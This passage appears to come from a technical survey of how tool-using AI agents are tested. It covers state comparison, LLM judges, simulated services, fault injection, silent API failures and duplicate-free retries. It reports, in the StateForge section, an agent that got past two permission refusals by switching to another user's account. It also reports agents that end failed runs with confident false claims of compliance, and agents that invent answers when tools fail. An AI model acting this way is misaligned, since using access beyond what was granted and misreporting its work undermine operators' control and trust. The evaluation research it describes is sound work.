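where score₊ is the result for the milestones and score₋ the result for the minefields. ToolSandbox mainly uses minefields for impossible tasks. If a task requires the current time and no tool provides it, any call to the tool that calculates time differences must contain an invented value, so that call is a minefield.

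In the kettle example, a tester could make "the agent cancels order 1047" a minefield. That would catch the mistake she was worried about, but not the changed address. Abrich describes an experiment that shows this problem. Another researcher, Sun, inserted 110 harmful changes into correct final states from τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld. The official checks rejected 100 of them, and all ten misses were collateral changes in ToolSandbox. The AppWorld sample contained no collateral changes, so the result gives little basis for comparing ToolSandbox with AppWorld.

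Milestones also take a lot of work to write. Two specialists wrote them for ToolSandbox's 1,032 scenarios, with one writing the tasks and the other playing the agent to test them. Lu and colleagues say that this requires deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. An unnecessary milestone causes the same problem as call matching. If the tester requires a search by name and ZIP code, an agent that searched by email loses marks.

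A test that checks only for forbidden events will favour agents that rarely act. In the published scores, which date from 2024 and are now outdated, GPT-4o had the highest average, 73.0 out of 100, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 69.2. Mistral-7B averaged only 29.8, but it scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks, where GPT-4o scored 42.0. Mistral often failed to call tools when it should have, and making no call is the right behaviour when no call can succeed.

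ToolSandbox does not test whether an agent asks the user for confirmation when it must, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A milestone could in principle require the agent to ask before the call, but the checking program would have to recognise the question however the agent worded it.

### Matching only the writes

Most harmless variation is in the lookups, so a tester can ignore them and match only the write actions. Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta built on its Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform, does this. Each write in the agent's run has to pair with a write in the reference solution, in an order that respects the dependencies between them. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model can compare free text such as the body of an email.

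ToolTalk's 2023 rule was a step in this direction because it allowed unnecessary lookups, but it still required every call in the reference. Under write matching, the agent that found the customer by email passes, and the one that changed a second order fails because its extra write has no match in the reference. An agent that issues the same refund twice fails for the same reason.

Write matching is useful where nobody can read the final database. It also records changes that an agent later reversed. If an agent cancels order 1047 by mistake and then reinstates it, the final database may look correct even though the customer may have received two alarming emails. However, write matching can fail an agent that reaches the right result through different writes. For example, an agent that changes an order's address and payment method in two calls could fail if the reference makes both changes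 in one.

### Asking a language model to read the trace

An LLM judge receives the trace and a question or list of criteria, and returns a verdict. It needs no reference database and can assess things that are hard to check in code, such as whether "Shall I go ahead with the kettle for your own address?" counts as naming the order. It is the only check in the table that can easily fail the agent for not asking for confirmation.

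The judge's verdict is limited by its criteria. Fei and colleagues show that if the only criterion is that Alice's address is correct, a run passes even when the agent also changed Bob's. To catch this error, the judge would need a criterion about other records and would have to notice the extra call among what may be dozens.

Judges seem to have difficulty identifying harmful side effects. AgentHorizon, a benchmark described by Abrich, tests judges on recordings of agents using computers. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best of the judges tested on runs with harmful side effects, but it named the right kind of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 such runs. Naming the kind of mistake is harder than detecting that something went wrong, so the share of bad runs it would reject could be higher.

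An agent's own account of its work can mislead judges that tend to accept a confident closing message. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents follow long company handbooks, reports that nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the rules, often citing the sections it had broken. It calls the agent's self-report "the least reliable artifact in the trajectory". For anything that can be checked in the database, comparing records is cheaper than using a judge and doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

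### Right result, skipped check

In the kettle case, the agent never asked for confirmation, but the final database was correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar fault, in which an agent changes a record without first looking up the facts that determine whether the change is allowed. Its measure excludes missing confirmations, so it would not count the kettle case.

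Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM give the example of an airline that allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. A customer says she booked this morning, and the agent takes her word for it and cancels without opening the reservation. If she is telling the truth, the final database is correct, though the same behaviour would have given her a refund she wasn't owed if she had booked last month. The researchers call it a *near-miss* when the agent is right by luck like this.

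To find such runs they use ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into short programs called guards. The guard for a cancellation looks up the reservation and compares the booking time with the clock. ToolGuard normally runs a guard before the agent's call and blocks the call if it breaks a rule. Here, the guards run on finished conversations:

1. For each write call in the run, a program executes the guard and notes every lookup the guard makes.
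2. It searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information. A list of the customer's reservations will do if it includes the booking time.
3. If it finds neither, the agent acted without the information.

Let *Q*(*w*) be the facts that the guards need for a write *w*, and let *R_q* be the lookups that could supply fact *q*. The write is adequately informed if, for every *q* in *Q*(*w*), at least one lookup in *R_q* comes before *w*. A run is a near-miss if it ends in the expected state but contains a write that isn't adequately informed.

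Six models each attempted the 50 airline tasks of a corrected version of τ²-bench four times, giving 200 runs per model.

| Model | Runs that missed the expected state | Runs with at least one write | Near-misses, as a share of runs with a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 48.0% | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 116 | 12.1% |
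| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% | 144 | 8.4% |

The usual success rate is a poor guide to near misses. Gemini 3 Pro reached the expected state most often, but its near-miss rate was well above GPT-oss-120b's. Qwen's near-miss rate is misleadingly low because it made writes in many runs where it shouldn't have, which enlarges the denominator.

For all six models, the denominator of the table's near-miss rate includes runs with a write that ended in the wrong state, which by definition can't be near-misses. Among runs that a state comparison would pass, the share with a skipped lookup is therefore at least as high as the rate in the table, and probably higher.

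The result also depends heavily on the program that searches for lookups. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of all runs for each of two agents. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex found the same near-misses, but its false alarms would have raised the rates to 17% and 20%. Rabinovich and colleagues used the Claude-written program for the table. Since they chose it by its performance on those 400 runs, it may do somewhat worse on the other four agents.

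Most near-misses came from agents that moved a customer to a different flight without checking that the new flight was available. The agents most often skipped the flight-status lookup, one of two lookups that Rabinovich and colleagues added to the benchmark so that agents could make every check the policy requires. Agents could also learn the status in other ways, and the search accepted those too. The rates are only for this set of tools and a single airline policy.

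*PolicyGuide* (2026) instead measures how many successful write calls in passing runs lacked a required lookup. For a plain agent, the share was 25.4% in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail. Guidance through the whole workflow reduced it to 15.6% and 34.7%. With only a guard on individual actions, it was higher in airline, at 32.5%, and almost unchanged in retail, at 47.3%. The missing lookups matter less if the guard does the lookup itself before allowing a call, as in ToolGuard.

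### Does the route matter if the result is right?

People judge agents by outcomes because they can't list every acceptable sequence of calls. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checks final records, accepting any valid sequence and rejecting wrong, missing or extra effects. An outcome check also keeps working when the shop adds a faster lookup tool, whereas a list of required steps needs an update.

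Rules about the steps an agent takes can also be wrong or irrelevant. In the *Willful Disobedience* example, the agent cancelled a reservation without reopening it to verify the change, and τ²-bench gave it full marks. AgentPex, the system that paper presents, also rated the outcome correct, but faulted the agent for skipping the check because it was a step in a plan that AgentPex itself had predicted. Other rules that AgentPex extracts from the airline agent's instructions say that the agent should make one tool call at a time and not write to the customer in the same turn, which doesn't matter to a customer whose flight is correctly cancelled.

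One reason to judge the process is that a test covers only one situation. An agent that doesn't check the booking date will be right when the customer is honest, but a deployed agent will also meet dishonest customers. *Willful Disobedience* gives a similar reason for reopening the reservation: tool calls can fail silently or return old data, and an agent that never checks again will assume they worked. Order can also matter. In Sierra's example of a disputed card payment, the agent should freeze the card, open the dispute and then issue a temporary credit. If it issues the credit first, the final records may still look the same.

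Checking that an agent looked up a fact doesn't show that it took proper care. *HANDBOOK.md* describes runs in which the agent retrieved the fact that should have stopped it and went ahead anyway. Near-Miss would count such a write as informed. A state comparison would usually catch it, because ignoring the fact tends to produce the wrong result, but it misses some cases that Near-Miss catches.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the tester can choose the situation. She can rerun the airline task with a reservation made last month and a customer who still says it was booked "this morning". An agent that skips the lookup will then cancel a booking it should have kept, and an ordinary database comparison will fail it. She can test confirmation the same way, with a simulated customer who would say "no, keep it" if the agent named order 1042. An agent that doesn't ask will leave the database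 in the wrong state. τ²-bench already has a similar case, in which the customer accepts a full cancellation only if the refund goes to a gift card.

This requires an extra task for each check an agent might skip, and the agent may happen to make the lookup in the run where it matters. A process check can find the omission in any run, including real conversations where nobody knows the right final state. Some rules also matter regardless of the result. If a bank must verify every caller's identity, a transfer to the rightful owner without verification is still a breach, and the final state of the database won't reveal it, however the database is set up.

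*HANDBOOK.md* recommends enforcing the most important rules in software around the tools instead of relying on the model to follow them. For example, a shop's order system could refuse any cancellation without a recorded confirmation. A tester could then verify this with an ordinary API test that sends `cancel_order` without the confirmation and checks that order 1042 stays open.

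## What stands in for the real service during a test?

A tester can compare databases only if she can reset and read the records, so she can't do this with the payment company's database. The shop's own live system is also a poor place to test. If she ran the kettle conversation five times there, the first run would cancel order 1042, the warehouse would stop packing it, and the customer would receive an email. The other four runs would then start with the order already cancelled.

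Strands Agents' developer guide *ToolSimulator* lists rate limits, outages and the exposure of personal data among the reasons not to run hundreds of test cases against live APIs. Some services also charge for each call. Live data change over time, so a test that expects today's exchange rate may fail tomorrow even if the agent does the same thing.

Some testers keep the real service and give the agent a test account. Others use a *simulated service*, a program or model that answers tool calls in place of the real one. The table starts with the option closest to the real service.

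| What answers the call | How the tester gets order 1042 back | What a passing test cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The live service, with a test account | Recreates it through the service's own interface | Effects beyond the account, such as money reaching a customer's bank |
| Recorded responses | Nothing to restore, because no call changes anything | Whether a write worked |
| A program with its own database | Copies the starting database again | Any behaviour of the real service that the program leaves out |
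| A language model playing the service | Resets a description of the starting records | Whether the real service would have given the same answers |

### Live servers with test accounts

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects agents to the official remote interfaces of Notion, a service for shared documents, and GitHub, which hosts software projects. Its other tasks use local servers for a folder of files, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Each run begins from one of 38 starting states shared among the 127 tasks. The Notion states come from widely used page templates, and the GitHub states come from projects with a realistic history of changes. When the agent finishes, a script checks the result and the software resets the environment.

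Resetting a local service can be as simple as copying a folder or reloading a database. Testers outside Notion can't reload its database, so they have to delete what the agent left behind and recreate the page from its template. This restores the page but can't recall notifications that have already been sent.

An expert spent three to five hours preparing each of these tasks. After completing the task, the expert altered the final state to test whether the script could distinguish a right result from a wrong one. The finished scripts average 210 lines of code.

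GPT-5, the best model in the September 2025 comparison, solved 76% of the tasks on PostgreSQL, a local service, but only 48% on GitHub and 42% on Notion, which are remote. Wu and colleagues think that models do better on local services because training data for them are easier to collect. But GPT-5 did worse in the local browser (43%) than on GitHub, and another model did better on Notion than on any local service. The tasks also differ between services, so the scores don't show how much harder a remote service makes the same task.

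*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests agents on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers, which offer 220 tools in total. It avoids mock servers because they limit how well the results predict performance in real use. But operators can change live servers at any time, so two agents tested a month apart may not have faced the same service.

### Recorded responses

Recorded responses let a test use the real service's answers without calling the service. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 call tools on 240 public MCP servers, which offer 993 tools, and saved every call with its response. They then wrote tasks that the saved responses could answer. In one task, a user asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart. The recorded lookups gave 1994 and 1997, so the expected answer is amazon.com, by three years.

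An agent seldom makes exactly the calls that someone recorded. It may spell a search term differently or ask for another file format. Firefly therefore looks up each new call in two stages:

1. **A program searches the recording.** If a recorded call has exactly the same input, the program returns the recorded response. If the recording holds nothing similar, it returns an error. In all other cases it passes the most similar recorded calls to a language model.
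2. **The model compares the calls.** If the new call means the same as a recorded one, for example because only a plural differs, the model returns the recorded response unchanged. If the difference is a minor detail, such as asking for CSV instead of JSON, it writes a new response based on the recorded ones. If the call asks for something else, it returns an error.

Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls made during evaluation. The program found an exact match for 33.1% of them. The model selected a recorded response for 18.4%, wrote a new one for 13.8% and rejected 34.7%. Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real output, but this excludes the rejected calls. When those are included, 51.5% of calls received a real response.

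If the test invented answers instead of rejecting a third of all calls, an agent might base its conclusion on a fact that no service ever returned. With an error, the agent can at least detect that the call failed. Each task also came from a recorded sequence of calls, so it can be solved correctly using only calls in the recording.

An agent that finds another valid route may receive an error for it. Lu and colleagues argue that this is rare. In successful runs, 13.8% of calls differed in major ways from the recorded ones, compared with 66.8% in failed runs, and they conclude that the simulator mostly returns errors for calls that were wrong anyway. The comparison doesn't establish this, because if the simulator rejected a good call and that made the run fail, the call would also be counted in the failed group.

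Some tools return different responses to the same request, such as a weather tool from one day to the next or a fortune-telling tool on every call. Firefly therefore prioritizes the recorded calls that the current task is based on, so that the agent gets the same response that was used to produce the expected answer.

A more basic limit is that a recording doesn't reflect the changes an agent makes. Lu and colleagues started from about 3,000 servers and kept only those that need no login and store no state between calls. The shop's order system does store state, so after the agent cancelled order 1042, a recorded lookup would still list it as open.

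### Services written as code

A simulated service with its own database stores the changes each call makes, so later calls can see them. τ-bench's shop and AppWorld's payment app work this way, and people wrote both by hand. Language models can now generate such services, which raises the question of who tests the generated services.

Fei and colleagues, who score agents by the changes they make, also generate the services that the agents change. Their system, StateForge, produced 544 services for training agents, each a Python program with about 51 tools. An order system might have customers, orders, products and stock, and rules against cancelling a shipped order or letting stock fall below zero. Every tool has a contract that states its arguments, whether it reads or writes, which records it may change and when it must fail.

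The contracts make it possible to test the tools automatically. StateForge runs sequences of calls and saves the state before and after each one, then checks that

- a read has changed nothing;
- a write has changed only the records its contract allows;
- a call with an invalid argument, or one that breaks a business rule, has returned an explicit error and left the state that the contract prescribes.

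For the kettle shop, one such sequence would call `cancel_order` on a shipped order, which should return an error. When a check fails, StateForge repairs the code and repeats the affected checks. It discards any service it can't repair.

These checks compare a service with its own contract, not with a real shop. This matters in one published example, where an agent had to remove an amenity from a hotel's record and put it back, and the test secretly revoked its account's administrator rights. After two refusals, the agent looked up other users' roles, switched to a different account and finished the job. Fei and colleagues present this as a successful recovery, though they acknowledge that a matching state does not establish that an action was authorised or safe in a real application. In a real company, using someone else's account to get around a refusal could be a security incident.

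#### Services that change between versions

Real services also gain and lose tools. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) generate successive versions of a simulated shop and a simulated airline. They describe each service as a graph whose nodes are data fields and whose arrows are tools that lead from one field to another. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the system generates matching code, data and unit tests, which are small programs that call a function and compare its result with the expected one. The changes come in a fixed order: the shop gains a capability, such as buying now and paying later, then gains a shortcut that replaces several lookups, and finally loses some tools. Fifty sequences of changes gave 200 versions of the shop, including the originals, and five gave 20 versions of the airline.

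The unit tests ran every changed line of code, and 90.8% of those for the shop passed. Li and colleagues analysed the failures and found that 51% came from mistakes in the tests and 23% from rare cases with little practical effect. Only 10% of the failures, or about 1% of all the tests, affected what a tool did. By this measure, 96% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions had no faulty tools, and the system removed the rest. The airline figure is uncertain because it is based on at most 20 versions.

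A failed unit test is therefore weak evidence that a generated tool is broken. A pass may also be weak evidence that the tool works, because the same system writes the tools and the tests, and a misreading of the intended change can end up in both. If a faulty `cancel_order` passed its tests, the benchmark would record the failed cancellation as the agent's error.

If the stand-in is written in code, a tester can withdraw tools to see how the agent responds. GPT-5 completed 56% of the steps in the original shop's tasks and 45% after the shop lost some tools, while its average number of calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6. Li and colleagues found that it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Part of the drop may come from differences in the tasks, since each version of the shop has its own.

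### Services played by a language model

A language model can simulate a tool by answering calls from the tool's description alone, which saves the effort of writing or generating a program for each tool. ToolEmu, an early system from 2023, used GPT-4 this way so that researchers could look for risky agent behaviour without building the tools or exposing a real account.

A simulated service has to keep its answers consistent from one call to the next. If it confirms that order 1042 is cancelled and two calls later lists it as open, the agent can't be expected to behave sensibly. Fixed responses have the same problem, so Strands Agents recommends linking tools to a shared state where each tool can see the others' changes. It also recommends adding some tests against the live interface for critical steps.

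Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, keep the state as a text that a model updates after every call. They built Gecko to let an agent rehearse a task before attempting it with real tools, but the simulator does the same work as one for testing. It handles a call in four steps:

1. **Validate the arguments.** Fixed rules check the tool's name, the required fields and the data types. A model then looks for values that have the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a stock tool expects the ticker AAPL.
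2. **Write a response.** A model receives the call, the tool's description and the current state, and produces an answer in the right format.
3. **Update the state.** If the cart held three apples and the agent removed one, the new state has two.
4. **Judge the task.** Once the agent has finished its attempt, a model compares the state and the calls with a checklist drawn from the user's request.

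In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the fixed rules caught every malformed call, but the model caught only 63–71% of the calls with a wrong meaning, depending on which model they used. A simulated shop may therefore accept some requests that a real one would refuse.

They also measured how much the simulated answers mislead the judge. The judge recognised 96.7% of successful attempts when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failed attempts in both cases, so it mistook one failure in eight for a success.

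#### What happens when a record is missing

When a read requests data that isn't in the state, Gecko instructs the model simulating the service to make up realistic values instead of reporting that nothing was found. This keeps a rehearsal going when the state is incomplete, but in a test it would hide the agent's mistakes. For example, if the agent mistypes an order number and looks up 1024, which doesn't exist, a real shop would return an error, while the simulated one would return made-up order details.

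PayPal's STATEGEN, which Khedar and colleagues presented in June 2026, has the stricter rule. (It is a different system from StateGen, the 2025 tool that generates sequences of API calls.) Each test scenario lists the facts that the company's systems hold, and these form the starting state *S₀*. When the agent makes call *aₜ*, one model writes the response *rₜ* and another updates the state:

*rₜ* = Tool(*d*, *Sₜ₋₁*, *aₜ*)  and  *Sₜ* = State(*Sₜ₋₁*, *aₜ*, *rₜ*),

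where *d* is a template that describes what the tool can do. A fact may be in *Sₜ* only if it was in *S₀* or if a call with permission to write created it. Order 1024 is in neither group, so the lookup has to return an error.

Khedar and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that this eliminates invented records "by construction", because the rule is part of the models' instructions, which a model can break. Their main evidence is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, across 49,331 conversations. An LLM judge gave the scores, and it was asked whether the *agent* had invented anything, so they are only indirect evidence about the simulated tools.

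The starting facts can also be wrong. A scenario might have a customer dispute a charge that isn't in the company's records, and every conversation built on it would go wrong. STATEGEN therefore checks its scenarios before using them. For example, a program checks that a dispute refers to at least one transaction.

#### Running the reads for real

A model that simulates the shop has to guess what is in the shop's database. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this guessing hurts performance on τ²-bench, where the agent can see the records only through its tools. GPT-5-mini first rehearsed each task in Gecko, then attempted it with the benchmark's own tools, and only the second attempt counted. Gecko simulated every tool in one version and only the writes in the other, where the reads went to the benchmark's database.

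| Rehearsal | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| All tools simulated | 75.2% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| Real reads, simulated writes | 78.5% | 65.0% | 71.8% |

Rehearsal raised the average by 6.5 points with real reads, but by only 2.1 points when the agent practised on invented reservations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, meaning that the simulated records diverge from the real ones. For example, if Gecko invents a seat on a full flight, the agent may rehearse a plan that can't work.

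The experiment measures drift only through its effect on a later attempt, and doesn't count how many simulated answers were wrong. The airline domain has 50 tasks, so the gain of 2.5 points with everything simulated is little more than one task. Neither database was live. A simulator would have more chances to make mistakes on a service whose records change during the test, and Zhang and colleagues advise against using Gecko for tools that depend on rapidly changing data.

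Mixing real reads with simulated writes can confuse agents that check their work. A simulated cancellation doesn't change the real record, so an agent that cancelled order 1042 and then looked it up to verify the change would find it still open, unless the simulator also updated the result of that read.

### Making the stand-in fail

A substitute lets the tester make responses wrong on purpose, which no live service offers. In *fault injection*, the substitute returns an error, an incomplete result or false data at a chosen point. *AgentCheck* (2026) runs the agent twice on the same task and changes only one tool response, so any difference between the runs can be traced to that response. After a developer changes the agent, *AgentCheck* repeats the same fault to see whether the fix worked.

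Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether agents notice false data. They gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered what these tools returned. A search for the German chancellor might return Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. Among runs in which the agent received false content, the *adoption rate* is the share in which it passed that content on. The *override rate* is the same share for only the questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

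| Altered tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is more worrying because it measures how often agents abandoned a correct answer they could give without the tool. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results. In their reasoning, some agents questioned the false data, but they still gave it to the user without a warning. Telling agents to verify tool results lowered the adoption rate for all three tools.

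A shop should be careful about applying this to its own agent, because the agent can learn the status of order 1042 only from the order system and is usually right to believe it. A useful fault has to contradict something else the agent can see. For example, the tester could make the order lookup list the kettle as unshipped while the delivery tool reports that it arrived on Monday.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared nine kinds of fault. The agents worked with real files, small databases and a local web server, and each of the 30 tasks had another route to the answer. The table gives the outcomes for five of the faults, averaged over four models.

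| Fault | Correct answer | Invented or wrong answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data that looks complete | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents did the most harm when nothing looked wrong. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because this fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. Some results, for instance, had only one row and couldn't lose any.

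Agents mostly reported a clear refusal honestly, though they rarely found the other route when they lacked permission. Kaynar and colleagues also found that the kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in invented answers and the choice of model 3.8%, both small shares. A tester who injects only error messages would therefore miss the fault that most often misleads agents.

Both studies scored what the agents said without measuring what they changed, so they don't show what an agent does when `cancel_order` times out after the shop has already cancelled the order and sent the refund. A tester could find out by using a service written as code, making the tool time out after it has updated the database, and counting the refunds at the end.

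## Why is it hard to confirm what happened on a real service?

A real service may behave differently from a stand-in built from its documentation. For example, it may ignore a search filter it can't parse, which hardly any documentation mentions. This is a *silent failure*, meaning that the call reports success although the service ignored or misread all or part of the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures on live commercial services and examined how agents deal with them.

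### Finding a filter that the service ignored

One of the services searches for people by job and employer. A caller who wants vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees has to write the rank as `vp` and the range with a comma. Li and colleagues tried four versions of the request:

| Rank | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
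| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

All four calls returned HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. The second response was empty, so an agent that received it might conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third call, which had a hyphen in place of the comma, returned exactly as many results as a call with no size filter, so the service must have discarded the filter. The third response is more dangerous than the second because a long list of real people looks less suspicious than an empty result.

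Nobody could detect the discarded filter from the third response alone. SilentProbe therefore compares three calls for each parameter:

- *C*, a base call without the parameter;
- *A*, the same call with a valid value for it;
- *B*, the same call with an altered value, such as a synonym or another format.

Let sig(·) be the number of results together with a fingerprint of the first five. If the service rejects *B*, the error is explicit. If sig(*B*) = sig(*A*), the service interpreted the altered value correctly. If *B* returns nothing although *A* returned something, or if sig(*B*) = sig(*C*), the call failed silently. Any other result means the service read the value as something else, which is also a silent failure. In the example, *A* gives 28,417 results and both *B* and *C* give 160,884.

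The comparison works only if the valid value changes the result. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters because their valid values did not change it, and the service may always ignore some of these parameters. They also sent each base call twice because live data change. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042.

### Rules that a program can enforce

Li and colleagues scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The best predictor of a silent failure was how the vendor had published the rule that the call broke. Some rules are in the API's schema, a machine-readable description that can list the permitted values. Others are stated only in prose for human readers. Among the calls that services did not interpret correctly, the service reported the error in all 111 cases where the call broke a machine-checkable rule, but failed silently in 44 of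 the 61 where the rule was stated only in prose.

All the calls went through Monid, a platform that gives customers access to many vendors' services and validates each request against the schema first. Monid rejected 110 of the 111 calls before they reached a vendor. It couldn't check the rules written in prose, so it passed on the calls that broke them. The results therefore don't mean that vendors with better schemas run more careful servers.

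The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering at US companies. In 94 runs the agent ended up with an empty result because it had used a term the service did not recognise. In 11 of these runs (12%) it tried a different term but never found one that worked. Li and colleagues count trying another term as detecting the failure. For information security staff, the accepted term was `it`, but agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec". In 41% of the 94 runs the agent told the user that there were no such people, and in 12% it made up a number. Most answers included some hedge, but the user had even less information than the agent to resolve the doubt.

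The description of the department field gave one example, "executive", out of eighteen accepted terms, and the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues put the accepted terms in the schema, the models failed in 0 of 89 attempts. When the prose description listed every term, they failed in 9 of 178. A shop can't edit another company's schema, but it can usually list the accepted values in the tool description it gives its own agent.

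The probe misses calls that succeed but don't match what the user asked for. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the agents searched for `used` in all 23 calls, because the description mentioned only "used or new". The service correctly returned used cars, so only a comparison with the user's request could reveal the mistake.

All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, a company that validates requests, and the result suits its business. Their audit of 2,501 public API descriptions, which did not depend on the platform, found that 15.2% of parameters had at least one machine-checkable constraint, although many of the others, such as a person's name, may not need one.

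SilentProbe also measured only queries. A write could fail in the same way. For example, if a payment company expects `amount_cents` and ignores a field called `amount`, a request to refund $40 of a $60 order might refund all $60 and report success. But a tester can't send three versions of a refund and compare the answers, because she might pay the customer three times.

### Checking before trying again

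The response to a write can also get lost. Suppose the agent requests a refund, the payment company pays it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the company. If the agent tries again, the customer may get two refunds.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulates this and three related problems. A service may complete only part of a request, for example by creating an invoice without its amount. It may make a change but keep showing the old record for a while, because the lookup reads a copy of the database that has not been updated yet. Or another program may change the record first, so the agent's request no longer applies.

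Their remedy is a program between the agent and its tools that checks a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of the backend state after the action has worked. For the refund, this could be "order 1042 has exactly one refund, and it is for $40". After an unclear response, the program waits briefly and runs a read-only check with three possible answers:

- *True*: the change is there, so the program reports success and does not retry.
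- *False*: the change is not there, so it sends the request again.
- *Unknown*: the evidence doesn't settle the matter, so it waits and checks again.

A check needs a third answer besides true and false because a service's records can lag. If refunds take two minutes to appear in the payment company's list, a check after ten seconds finds no refund whether or not the company has paid one. A check limited to true or false would return false, and the program would send a second refund. After two minutes, an empty list is much better evidence that the refund never happened, so whoever writes the check has to know how long the lag can be.

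Mansoor and colleagues tested this with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried without checking produced a duplicate in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for the agent with the verifier. In the other task, recording an invoice, the rates were 76% and 20%. The comparison favours the verifier because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking.

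A separate experiment tested whether retrying helped at all:

| After an unclear response | Task success | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, then retry if the change is missing | 72% | 28% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |

With about 25 runs per method, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from checking.

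The postcondition has to check everything that matters. In the welcome-message task, the agent with the verifier had a 100% success rate even though a fifth of its runs at the highest fault level contained a duplicate. The published postcondition requires only that the customer is active and has an activation time, so a second welcome message would not violate it. AppWorld's test for the dinner payments had the same gap.

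The program also reports failure if the answer is still "unknown" when it runs out of attempts, even though the change may have gone through. An agent that relies on this report could tell the customer that she has no refund when the money is already on its way.

### Why waiting and reading may not be enough

A check can also come too early, while the service is still working on the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that an agent can't solve this problem by reading the service's state, however many times it does so, unless it knows how long a request can take.

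Compare two situations after a refund request times out. In the first, the request is lost and will never execute. In the second, the service executes it after a delay δ. Until the refund appears in the records, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both. An agent that always completes the task in the first situation must send the request again within some time *T*. Let λ be the time it takes for a change to become visible. If

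δ > *T* + λ,

the agent will also send the request again in the second situation, and the customer will get two refunds. If the agent knows that no request takes longer than Δ, it can wait for Δ + λ and then read the records. Few APIs document such a limit.

Li measured the problem in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software releases. Li instructed agents to do everything exactly once and used a program to count the effects without relying on the agents' reports. The table gives the results for the strongest models.

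| What happened to the first request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service executed it after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Strong models nearly always checked whether the change had been made before retrying, which was enough to avoid duplicates when the change was already visible. Weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of the episodes with a lost reply. In the last row, the agent may have done nothing wrong, since the network repeated the request by itself.

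Services can prevent these duplicates by accepting an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request. The service executes a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key on every write, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when it retried.

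Late changes are a problem for the tester too. If she reads the refund list as soon as the conversation ends, the test may pass a minute before a second refund appears. LIMBO completes all outstanding requests before it grades an episode, but a live payment company won't do that on demand, so she has to read the list again later.

### When every call succeeds and the result is still wrong

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes how a series of calls can also go wrong, even when each call works. Its *effect history* lists what happened in the outside world separately from what the agent's software observed. A payment, for example, either happened or did not, but the software's observation of it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown".

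In one of their examples, an agent has €1,500 to book a trip and, to save time, books the flight and the hotel in parallel:

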